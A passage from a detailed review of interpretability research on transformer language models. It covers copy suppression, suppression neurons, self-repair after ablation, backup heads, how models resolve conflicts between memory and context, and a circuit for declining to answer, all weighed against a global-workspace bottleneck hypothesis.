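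Copying was part of the cause. In the 160-million-parameter model, Dahiya and Blondin selected 21 heads that seemed to worsen the preference and replaced their outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name. This raised the logit difference by 0.80. They then changed the name these heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, but not at the second. The heads' contribution shifted to the substituted name, which is good evidence that they copy names rather than just happening to raise "John".

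Dahiya and Blondin searched for the head that later counteracts this in the model at the end of training. They replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, and picked the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the right name. They then examined that head in copies of the model saved earlier in training. In the table, "low point" is the saved copy with the lowest accuracy, and a more negative output means a stronger push against the repeated name.

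| Model | Head | Attention to the second "John", low point → end | Output along the direction of "John", low point → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | L8H9 | 0.009 → 0.934 | −0.034 → −6.22 |
| Pythia 410M | L12H12 | 0.062 → 0.336 | −0.005 → −2.10 |
| Pythia 1B | L11H0 | 0.014 → 0.527 | −0.025 → −7.27 |

In the smallest model, the head's attention to the second "John" jumped from under 1% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000, as the model began to recover. The head's output kept strengthening after that.

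To test whether the head that becomes active during the recovery caused it, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's weights from the end of training into the model at its low point. Accuracy in the smallest model rose from 31.7% to 68.7%. Across the three models, the transplant closed between 35% and 68% of the gap in logit difference between the low point and the end of training. These weights are therefore enough to reverse the preference on many sentences, though other components must contribute to the full recovery. Removing the head from the fully trained models weakened their preference, but they were still right at least 78% of the time.

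To find out whether copying or suppression developed first, Dahiya and Blondin used another 160-million-parameter model, which they could examine every 50 steps around the transition. A group of copying heads was reliably harmful by step 1,800, while a group of suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6,000. This order fits the idea that suppression develops to correct crude copying, but doesn't establish it, because the researchers did not prevent copying during training to see whether suppression would still appear.

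The heads that Dahiya and Blondin traced also suppress "John", the wrong name, whereas L10H7 suppresses "Mary", the name that the model is about to output. Dahiya and Blondin do not show that their heads respond to a prediction of "John". The heads might just respond to the name occurring twice, as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small do, so it is safer to call them suppressing heads than copy-suppression heads.

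The larger Pythia models, with 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters, show a similar early dip. In both, disrupting the stream at the second "John" helps early in training and hurts at the end. The same reversal occurs in OLMo-1B, which is from a different family. Dahiya and Blondin do not trace the change to particular heads in these three models, so it is unclear whether the same mechanism is responsible. In two separately trained GPT-2 models, removing the head that later suppresses the name makes almost no difference early in training but lowers the logit difference by 1.5 to 1.9 at the end.

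### Suppression neurons in the last layers

MLP neurons can also suppress words. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measure each neuron's direct effect on the score of every word in the vocabulary. A suppression neuron has a strongly negative effect on a small group of related words and almost no effect on most others. One such neuron lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and another lowers those of the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which usually stand for years. "Prediction neurons" instead raise the scores of a group of related words.

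Gurnee and colleagues counted prediction and suppression neurons in five versions of GPT-2 Medium, each trained from a different random start. Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, but near the end, suppression neurons suddenly become the more common type. The same pattern appeared in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so it extends to models several times larger than those in which Dahiya and Blondin traced individual heads.

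Neurons that suppress a group of tokens, such as years, are active far more often when the next token belongs to that group than when it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when a word from the group is plausible but not certain. A model may have many neurons that raise the probability of a year and many that lower it, each making partly independent errors. Together, they could estimate whether a year comes next more reliably than any one of them alone.

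This correlation, however, has more than one possible explanation. A year-suppressing neuron might respond to an earlier prediction of a year in the residual stream, or to the same phrases in the text that led earlier layers to predict one. A researcher could distinguish these by removing the early prediction, leaving the text unchanged, and checking whether the neuron becomes less active.

### Feedback on a prediction

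In GPT-2 Small, the name mover heads raise the logit for "Mary". McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers' output also makes the two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, attend more to "Mary". Without the name movers, these two heads suppress the name less, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair that the researchers measured in this task. The text is the same with or without the name movers, so the two heads must be responding to what earlier components wrote.

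The two negative name movers also affect each other. In the circuit of Wang and colleagues, removing 10.7 alone raises the logit difference from about 3.1 to 3.27, and removing 11.10 alone raises it to 3.13. Removing both raises it to 4.07, far more than the two separate effects combined. Copy suppression explains this because 10.7 normally weakens the prediction before it reaches 11.10. Without 10.7, the prediction reaches 11.10 at full strength, and 11.10 suppresses it more.

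An engineer would call this negative feedback, because the strength of a signal determines how much the system reduces it. There is no loop, since a transformer runs through its layers only once for each token, but later layers can correct what earlier ones wrote. Mutual inhibition works differently, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that "love" starts with a logit of 6 and "war" with a logit of 5, and that feedback removes half the logit of any predicted word that is already in the text:

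feedback: "love" = 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 3, and "war" stays at 5

With mutual inhibition, each word instead loses half of the other's final value:

mutual inhibition: "love" = 6 − 0.5 × "war" and "war" = 5 − 0.5 × "love", which settle at about 4.7 and 2.7

Mutual inhibition widens the lead of "love" over "war", while feedback puts "war" ahead. If "war" loses all its support, "love" stays at 6 under mutual inhibition because nothing else suppresses it. Under feedback, it still falls to 3. Copy suppression works like feedback, since its three steps require a predicted word and an earlier occurrence of that word, but no competing word.

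A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so if two words from the text are both strong candidates, L10H7 may divide its attention between them and suppress each one less than if it were the only strong candidate. This possibility follows from how attention works, but McDougall and colleagues do not test it directly.

It is less clear whether this feedback serves to limit overconfidence. Most heads in GPT-2 Small concentrate the output probabilities on fewer words, but L10H7 spreads them more widely. McDougall and colleagues report that its direct effect reduces a measure of the model's overconfidence. However, removing this effect leaves the model underconfident overall, the opposite of what one would expect if the head reduces overconfidence. They regard the calibration results as compatible with all three explanations for why such heads form. L10H7 also worsens predictions almost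 as often as it improves them. This could happen if the head acts as a hedge whose occasional large improvements outweigh many small declines, or if it is a crude correction for copying that is often misapplied.

Copy suppression happens late in the network, so it has little opportunity to keep other processes from using the suppressed word. L10H7 is in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Small, and most of its effect on the training loss comes from its direct contribution to the logits. Up to half of its indirect effect passes through L11H10, another suppressing head. Suppression neurons are most common at the end of the network, where they have few later components to influence. The S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, act earlier and determine which name the name movers copy, but the indirect object task measures only the next word, so we can't tell from it whether "John" also becomes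 unavailable for anything else.

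## Self-repair after a component is removed

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three name mover heads in GPT-2 Small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the lead of "Mary" over "John" changed by only 0.28 from its usual 2.57 logits. This is partly because copy suppression weakens and partly because several other heads start to promote "Mary".

Researchers call it self-repair when a network keeps working after a component is removed. This bears on the workspace question because a workspace is supposed to have a bottleneck, and a network that can work without its most important components may not have one.

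### Measuring repair

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair by comparing two changes that follow when they ablate a head. One is the change in the right word's logit. The other is the change in the head's own direct effect on that logit:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, and ablation removes this direct effect. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

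The formula doesn't identify the source of the 0.3, which may be a later head that promotes the word more or a later suppressor that opposes it less. The result can also be negative for a helpful head, if later components work worse without its output. Rushing and Nanda call that downstream breakage and don't count it as repair.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer or one MLP layer with that layer's output on other prompts. They measured how much every later layer contributed to the model's top-ranked word before and after the replacement.

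McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer usually lowered the leading word's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. One would expect the drop to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation should also disrupt later layers that use the missing output. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the leading word, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

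In the intact model, the late MLP layers often lowered the logit of the leading word. They lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the word was removed.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show how cancellation differs from replacement. An early component adds *x* to a word's logit, and a later component adds an amount that depends on *x*. Under cancellation, the later component subtracts whatever the early one adds, so the total is zero with or without the early component. Under replacement, the later component adds nothing while the early one works and adds the missing *x* when it fails, so the total is always *x*. Ablating the early component doesn't change the output in either case, although the two components give the word net support only under replacement.

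In Chinchilla, the two responses were strongest at the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating early layers mostly changed what later attention layers contributed, while ablating layer 23 of 32 mostly made the MLP layers suppress less. Repair was most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance, so the most regular repair in the study involved little replacement.

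Self-repair doesn't require dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network so that it can't depend too much on any one of them. Wang and colleagues, who first saw self-repair in GPT-2 Small, suspected that dropout caused it, but Chinchilla also self-repairs, and Google DeepMind trained it without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components and so favour networks that keep working when this happens, but they did not test this.

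### How rescaling can look like repair

Factual prompts are a narrow sample, and ablating a whole layer is drastic. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head at a time and used ordinary text, including a million tokens from the Pythia models' training data. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They found some self-repair after ablating many of the later-layer heads in several model families.

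The repair was usually incomplete, and even for a single head it varied widely from one token to the next. It sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a head that promoted the right word raised that word's logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain all of the repair.

They also found repair where no later component could have supplied it. In Pythia models, the last attention layer and the last MLP layer work side by side, so a head in the last layer is followed only by the final rescaling, called LayerNorm. This step divides the stream by a scale *S* that is proportional to the stream's length. Write *r* for the final stream and *d* for the word's unembedding direction. Leaving out constant terms,

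logit = (*r* · *d*) / *S*

Ablating a head changes the stream by some vector Δ*h* and the scale from *S* to *S′*. The new logit is

(*r* · *d* + Δ*h* · *d*) / *S′* = (*S* / *S′*) × (logit + change in direct effect)

where the direct effect uses the original scale *S*. Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

change in logit = (*S* / *S′* − 1) × logit + (*S* / *S′*) × change in direct effect

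If a word has a logit of 10, a head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and the scale ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The formula for self-repair then gives 0.5 − 0.31 = 0.19, so a 2% change in the scale counts as repairing more than a third of the loss.

The ratio is usually above 1 because components that promote the same word tend to write in similar directions. Removing one of them shortens the residual stream vector, so the network divides by a smaller number. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation. The choice of ablation method can therefore change how much repair a researcher finds.

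Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can't change their order or restore what the head wrote. Suppose a rival word in the example has a logit of 8, which the ablated head didn't affect. Rescaling raises the rival to 8.16 and the favourite to 9.69, so the favourite leads by 1.53, up from 1.50 without rescaling. The repair adds 0.19 to the favourite's logit but only 0.03 to its lead over the rival.

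Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Some direct effects are close to zero, which makes the ratios very large, so the researchers capped the share for each token between 0 and 100% before averaging. They point out that an average of 30% could then partly reflect cases in which rescaling outweighed the entire direct effect. They take the number as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise measurement.

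### Weaker suppression and backup heads

Some self-repair does come from later components. Suppose an early head adds *x* to a word's logit and a later neuron, which responds to the head, subtracts 0.7*x*. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x* and the formula counts the other 0.7*x* as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, because the neuron no longer erases part of what the head wrote.

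A few neurons can account for much of the repair. After Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the strongest repairing neuron among the last layer's 11,008 made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was largest.

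Copy suppression produces the same kind of repair. When the name movers are removed, later heads change how much they add to the lead of "Mary". McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the total change to L10H7 and L11H10. The other 61% is the net change in the remaining heads, which include the backup heads.

Wang and colleagues define backup name mover heads as heads that don't normally copy the name to the output but do when the name movers are removed. Unlike the suppressing heads, they attend to "Mary" less when the name movers copy it. When the name movers are ablated, the backup heads therefore attend to the name more and copy it.

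It isn't clear which signal inhibits the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues removed the part that points in the output direction of "Mary" from what the name movers passed to later heads. Most of the backup heads behaved much as before, so they must respond to some other part of the name movers' output. Copy suppression can't explain these heads, because it depends on the prediction carried by the "Mary" direction.

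Rushing and Nanda suspect that name movers and backup heads respond to the same cue. When they gave the backup heads the version of the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began to copy names. On ordinary text, these heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. The name movers may come first, copy the name and leave a signal that no more copying is needed. This fits a hypothesis called iterative inference, in which each layer corrects the errors that remain in the stream's draft prediction. But Rushing and Nanda note that some basic heads, such as induction heads, don't seem to be repaired at all, which is unexpected under this hypothesis.

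The name movers inhibit the backup heads, but both would write "Mary". The inhibition therefore stops several heads from doing the same job and does not suppress any rival content.

Backup heads are hard to find because a perfectly dormant backup, like an irrelevant head, has no effect in the intact network. Gong and colleagues therefore ablated each of the other heads twice, once with the three name movers working and once without them, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. A known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. With the best method that examines only the intact network, it did so 67% of the time. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depth, the figure dropped to 40%, which is no better than chance. The backups evidently respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

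The backup heads also help compensate for the loss of the name movers. Ablating the name movers and the eight known backups together caused 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the heads their method had selected at their normal outputs, the lead of "Mary" fell sharply.

How much each mechanism contributes depends on the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) split the repair of the correct name's lead into parts that add up exactly. After they ablated the ten heads that most strongly copy the correct name in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, the repair totaled 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression contributed 0.32 and the remaining heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling. The 0.51 includes both replacement and any reduction in how much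 MLP neurons suppressed the name.

### Does ablation switch on a repair?

A network never loses a head in normal use, so it would be odd if it had learned to replace one. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the components that seem to react were already coupled to the missing one, and that ablation merely exposes the coupling. The paper is an October 2026 preprint from a company, Lexsi Labs, and they plan to release their code with the final version.

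Ordinary ablation compares just two states, with and without the component. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the signal in steps. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for just over half of the verdict. They set the core's activation by a dose, λ:

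- At λ = 1, the core has its normal value.
- At λ = 0, it is halfway between its values on the two statements, so it favours neither verdict.
- At λ = −1, it has the value that belongs to the other statement.

At each dose, they measured a later component's contribution by giving it the activation it would have on the paired statement and recording how much the right verdict's lead fell. Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, most components roughly followed a straight line:

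contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay. For example, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 at the normal dose and about +1.1 with the core reversed, summed over true and false statements. Fitting a line through these two points gives an own value of −0.5 and a γ of −1.6. With the core neutral, the neuron would still oppose the right verdict slightly, but by 1.6 less than usual. Researchers who only deleted the core's signal would count this 1.6 change as self-repair.

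The researchers tested 81 later components, mostly single neurons, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The contributions of 68 depended reliably on the dose, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. This is evidence against a switch that stays off until the core fails. It doesn't prove that the relation is exactly linear, since another smooth curve could pass through the same points.

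Standing opposition and recruitment can produce identical repair scores. One head might normally contribute −0.4 to the correct word's logit and drop to zero when a name mover is removed, while a backup head normally contributes nothing and rises to +0.4. Each change supplies 0.4 of repair, but removing the heads themselves would distinguish the two cases. Removing the opposing head would raise the logit only while the name mover is intact, whereas removing the backup head would lower it by 0.4 only after the name mover is gone.

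The two heads have the same slope. If the name mover's failure corresponds to λ = 0, both have a γ of −0.4, and only their own values differ (0 for the opposing head and +0.4 for the backup). A negative γ therefore doesn't show that a component opposes the answer in the intact model.

Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in two of GPT-2 Small's name movers and examined the ten heads from the known circuit that lie in later layers. Seven responded linearly, all with a negative slope γ. L10H7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup behaviour reported by Wang and colleagues is the release of a coupling that was already active. Yet five of the seven are backup heads, and another is a name mover, which normally promotes the correct name. The result shows that the name movers suppress these heads all the time, as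 McDougall and colleagues had also found. This is compatible with Gong and colleagues' evidence that the backup heads take over the copying when they are released.

Ahmad and colleagues also report that rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the response they checked, but this percentage and Rushing and Nanda's 30% measure different things. The 30% is the share of an ablated head's direct effect that rescaling makes up for, averaged over many heads. The 4.5% is the most that rescaling could explain of the change in a single later neuron, for three neurons in three models. The interventions also differ, since deleting a head's output tends to shorten the stream, while swapping in the value from another statement need not and can lengthen it at high doses. Ahmad and colleagues say that their check doesn't carry over to deletion.

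Another reason rescaling can't explain the change in the neurons they checked is that it multiplies a contribution by a positive number, which can't change the contribution's sign. These neurons went from opposing the verdict to supporting it.

### Does self-repair rule out a bottleneck?

Self-repair suggests an argument against a workspace in transformers:

1. If a network has a workspace with a bottleneck, a content must pass through the bottleneck to become available to many later processes.
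2. Removing the components that form the bottleneck would therefore cut the content off, and no later component could restore it.
3. When researchers remove the components that promote an answer, later parts of the network often restore much of its logit.
4. The answer must therefore have other routes to the output, so the removed components were not a bottleneck.
5. Since this happens for many heads in many models, transformers probably have no such bottleneck.

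The fourth step fails for much of the measured self-repair. Suppose an answer depends on a single component, which adds 1.0 to its logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The self-repair is then 0.7, even though the answer's only source is gone. Rescaling doesn't give the model another route to the answer either. Only replacement does, and the best evidence for it is the backup heads in the indirect object task.

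Self-repair seems to weaken as models grow. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They removed heads until the right name had lost 0.5 logits of direct support. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network more than made up for the loss, and the name's lead rose by 0.05. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the lead fell by 0.38. The larger model had less suppression to release, about 0.2 logits compared with 1.1 in the smaller one, and its other heads made up for much less of the remaining loss.

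The fifth step generalizes from the components that researchers have tested. A network could repair the loss of most heads and still have one component whose loss it can't repair, and a study of average repair would easily miss that component.

A more basic objection to the first two steps is that the workspace may be a shared format rather than a removable component as they assume. This format would be a set of directions in the residual stream that many components can write to and many can read. The name movers and their backups all write "Mary" to the stream, largely in the same output direction, so a later component that reads this direction gets "Mary" whichever head wrote it. The format could still have room for only a few contents at a time, which is the bottleneck workspace theory requires. Spare heads that can write the same name don't increase that room.

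To test for a shared format, a researcher would have to remove the direction that represents "Mary" from the residual stream at every layer, whichever component wrote it. If other processes could still use the name, it would be reaching them outside that format. McGrath and colleagues list as open the related question of whether the Hydra effect occurs for features as well as logits.

If a shared format were enough for a workspace, every transformer would have one, because every transformer has a residual stream. Supporters of this defence would still have to show that unrelated contents displace one another in that stream.

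The argument also relies on a narrow measure of self-repair, which these studies define by the logit of one word, or its lead over another, at one position in the text. Rushing and Nanda say they don't know how far their mechanisms apply to effects that don't show up directly in the logits. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small are in its last few layers, so they can restore "Mary" as the next word without restoring it for earlier layers that might have used it.

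Suppose an early component makes "Mary" available both for predicting the next word and for a comparison with another person in the story. A researcher ablates the component, and a late backup head fully restores the logit for "Mary". Self-repair is complete as measured by the logit, but the comparison may have failed. The logit could also stay low while the name remains available to other processes.

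The Chinchilla results don't settle which of these is more typical. After McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, most of the later attention layers contributed as much to the leading word as before. Those layers may never have used the missing output, or the compensating layer may have supplied them with the same features. McGrath and colleagues say that telling these explanations apart would require ablating several layers at once.

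## How rival answers are settled: memory against context, answering against declining

"Mary" and "John" both appear in the sentence the model is completing. In other cases, one candidate comes from the prompt and its rival from what the model learned in training. If a prompt claims that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital, the model can repeat "London" or recall "Warsaw". These conflicts make it easier to test whether rivals inhibit each other, because a researcher can strengthen one source without changing the other.

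### A head that recalls capitals

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) built 62,992 prompts by pairing 248 countries with the wrong capitals. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters gave the capital remembered from training 43% of the time and the false one from the prompt 26% of the time. The remembered answer won more often when either the country or the false capital was common in the training data. It also won more often in larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

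Yu and colleagues then measured how much each attention head raised one city's logit relative to the other's. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, head 15.7, in the 16th of 24 layers, consistently raised the remembered capital's logit relative to the false one's. Multiplying the head's value vectors (the information it copies) by −0.7 raised the false capital's share from 26% to 86.2% and lowered the remembered capital's from 43% to 4%.

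A negative factor reverses what the head writes, whereas a factor of zero would have removed the head. A head that promoted "Warsaw" now suppresses it, so "London" could win without becoming any stronger.

Pushing the model towards memory was much harder. Amplifying head 15.7 raised the share of remembered answers to only 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, because the MLP layers also store learned facts.

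The head's weights mainly promote geographical words, and the head isn't a general switch between memory and context, either. On CounterFact, a dataset of true and false statements about many subjects, the same scaling made both the remembered and the false answers less common, and the model more often gave answers that were neither.

### How the fact wins when the copy weakens

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used CounterFact to write prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The remembered answer (here "Apple") beat the copied one ("Google") in only 4% of cases in GPT-2 Small and 30% in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model.

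The logit lens can be used to trace the two answers through GPT-2 Small. In the early layers, "Apple" is strongest in the residual stream at the positions of the word "iPhone". At that word's position in the second sentence, the first MLP layer alone raises the average logit of the correct answer from 0.9 to 1.93. "Google" is strongest at the position where the prompt mentions it. Later attention heads carry both answers to the last position, where the model predicts the next word.

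At that position, both logits rise from below 1 to around 15. "Google" pulls ahead after the fifth layer and its lead keeps growing, but "Apple" continues to rise too. This makes it unlikely that "Google" completely suppresses "Apple", although it doesn't rule out weaker inhibition that slows the rise.

Several heads in layers 7, 9 and 10 do most of the copying. Two others, L10H7 and L11H10, supply about 70% of the total push in the opposite direction. These are the suppressing heads from the indirect object task. They attend to "Google" and lower its logit, but barely raise the logit of "Apple". Removing both heads cut the share of correct answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

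Ortu and colleagues also strengthened the two heads by multiplying their attention from the last position to "Google" by five. The model then gave the correct answer in 50% of cases. Doing the same to three heads in Pythia raised its share of correct answers from 30% to 50%. The heads' extra attention to the false answer weakens it, so the model gives the true answer more often.

L10H7 performs copy suppression, so it could lower the logit for "Google" even if the model had learned nothing about Apple. This does not by itself show memory overriding context.

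### What later studies changed

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested whether the heads specifically target false statements, and found that they suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true. The researchers put the true answer in the first sentence of the prompt, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple", then asked for the developer again. If the heads opposed only falsehoods, strengthening them should not have reduced accuracy, but GPT-2's correct answers fell below 90% when the researchers multiplied the attention by five, and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten. Pythia also fell below 70% at a factor of ten, and its wrong answers were usually "the" or "also".

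The original prompts also made memory seem more important than it was. In 62% of the GPT-2 set, the subject already contained the correct answer, as when the question is who developed "Microsoft Office 2007". With the two heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 answered 71% of these prompts correctly but only 23% of the others, where 45% of its answers were neither the true word nor the false one. Suppressing one copied word had often just let the model copy another from the prompt. Pythia relied less on such hints, and strengthening its heads raised correct answers on prompts without them from about 30% to about 40%.

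In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found that even without the false statement, GPT-2 Small's first choice was correct for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. The original study was meant to include only facts the model could recall. After they removed the faulty prompts, the main findings held up in both GPT-2 and Pythia.

The prompt's wording affected GPT-2's answers about as much as its heads did. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 answered correctly in 49.8% of cases, compared with 5% on the repeated sentences, with no change to its heads. The word-for-word repetition had made the model more likely to copy.

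Intervening on attention heads was much less successful in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model from Meta. Disabling its strongest copying head or amplifying the two heads that most favoured the fact had little effect, and the share of correct answers rose only from 15% to 22%. The competition in this model may involve many more heads, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones.

Which answer an attention head favours can depend on the question. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, Campregher and colleagues found that head L24H5 favours the false answer when the answer is a location and the true one when it is a language. Its average effect over all the prompts is close to zero, so the average alone would not reveal its role. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a similar result by Li and colleagues (2025), in which "memory heads" and "context heads" swapped roles after slight changes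 in the degree of conflict. The effect of combining several interventions also didn't always equal the sum of their separate effects. Either inhibition between the answers or self-repair could cause this.

A separate signal may influence whether a model answers from context or from memory. According to *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on a task that required them to choose between the two, and found a single direction in one layer that worked as a continuous "knob" between them. With such a knob, neither answer needs to inhibit the other. But the fine-tuning may have helped create the knob, so models without it might not have such a clean one.

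A model's stored knowledge can also conflict with an image. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports that in models that process both images and text, a small set of attention heads in the upper layers settles these conflicts. Attention tends to favour the image, while the MLP layers reinforce what the model learned in training.

### Do the rivals inhibit each other?

A model can settle on an answer without suppressing the alternatives. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied how a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters completes "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads read from "Colosseum" and raise the logits of words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others read from "country" and raise the logits of many countries, regardless of the landmark. A third group does both, and the MLP layers also raise the logits of many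 countries.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the landmark adds 3 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", while the word "country" adds 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" wins with 5, against 3 for "Rome" and 2 for "Spain", because it is the only word with support from both sources, and no component has lowered either rival's score.

The attention heads that read from the subject raise the scores of some words that don't fit the question. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads still promotes "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues found many such irrelevant attributes among the model's highest-scoring words, so the network doesn't remove them before it answers.

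Their prompts contain no false statements, but the account extends to the Polish example. The word "capital" would raise both "Warsaw" and "London", recall from "Poland" would add to "Warsaw", and copying from the prompt would add to "London". A suppressing head might then subtract from "London" because the prompt has already mentioned it. In this version, each answer's total accumulates independently of the other's.

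A researcher could test this by strengthening one answer early in the network and checking whether the other's own representation weakens. Suppose "Apple" receives an input of 6 and "Google" an input of 8, and the researcher adds 3 to "Apple". The table compares the results when each answer's total is computed separately with the results under mutual inhibition, where each answer loses half of the other's final value.

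| | "Apple", before → after | "Google", before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Separate totals | 6 → 9 | 8 → 8 |
| Mutual inhibition | 2.7 → 6.7 | 6.7 → 4.7 |

"Apple" overtakes "Google" in both rows, so only the second column, not the model's answer, distinguishes them. Yu et al., Ortu et al. and the two teams that repeated their work all judged the scaling experiments by which answer the model gave, so their results fit either row.

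Strengthening "Apple" would also change the final rescaling, so the researcher should check whether "Google" weakens more than an unrelated word does. They should measure this with a logit or a feature's activation rather than a probability.

Attention could produce a less obvious false positive. If a copying head attends more to "iPhone" once the representation of "iPhone" contains more of "Apple", the head has less attention left for "Google". "Google" would then weaken even though no component had compared the two answers. Repeating the experiment with the attention weights fixed at their original values would show whether this had happened.

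One behavioural finding looks more like the competition for limited capacity that workspace theory predicts, in which unrelated contents displace each other. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which six models did not use their learned answers in over 60% of cases when the prompt included a passage, even an irrelevant one. A passage about medieval poetry might, for example, stop a model from naming the director of *The Dark Knight*.

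But the missing answer may still have been strongly represented inside the model. A model that has learned to answer from the passage it is given might recall the director but not name him in its answer. Before attributing the omission to limited capacity, one would have to measure the director's representation with and without the passage.

### Why a model declines to answer

In the second contest, a factual answer to a question competes with the chatbot saying that it doesn't know, and each option favours a different first word.

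Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined this choice in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers with 30 million features, most of which are inactive on any given text. They used this network to draw attribution graphs, which map how strongly each active feature affects other features and the output. They then tested the maps by changing features in the original model.

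The model doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin. When it was given only the start of a sentence about which sport he plays, with no chat format, it guessed pickleball. When it was asked in the chat format, it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him.

The graph for the apology has two routes to the output. Features for sports push towards naming a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushes towards the apology. The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active in almost any chat between a user and the assistant, so the model tends to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency, and they also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

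To answer a question, the model must suppress its default of declining. When the question is about Michael Jordan instead of Batkin, features specific to Jordan activate more general features for known entities and known answers. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the "can't answer" features weakened and the model gave a false answer, naming a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the known-answer features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" instead of the sport.

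Lindsey and colleagues strengthened one group of features and saw another group weaken, which is close to the experiment missing from the work on memory and context. Part of that weakening may come from their method, which holds earlier activations at set values up to a chosen layer and so guarantees that some features respond as the graph predicts. They therefore put more weight on the changes in the model's answers.

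Activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, which didn't fit the proposed circuit. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their normal strength to get interesting effects, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism. More generally, their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

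### Recognising names in other models

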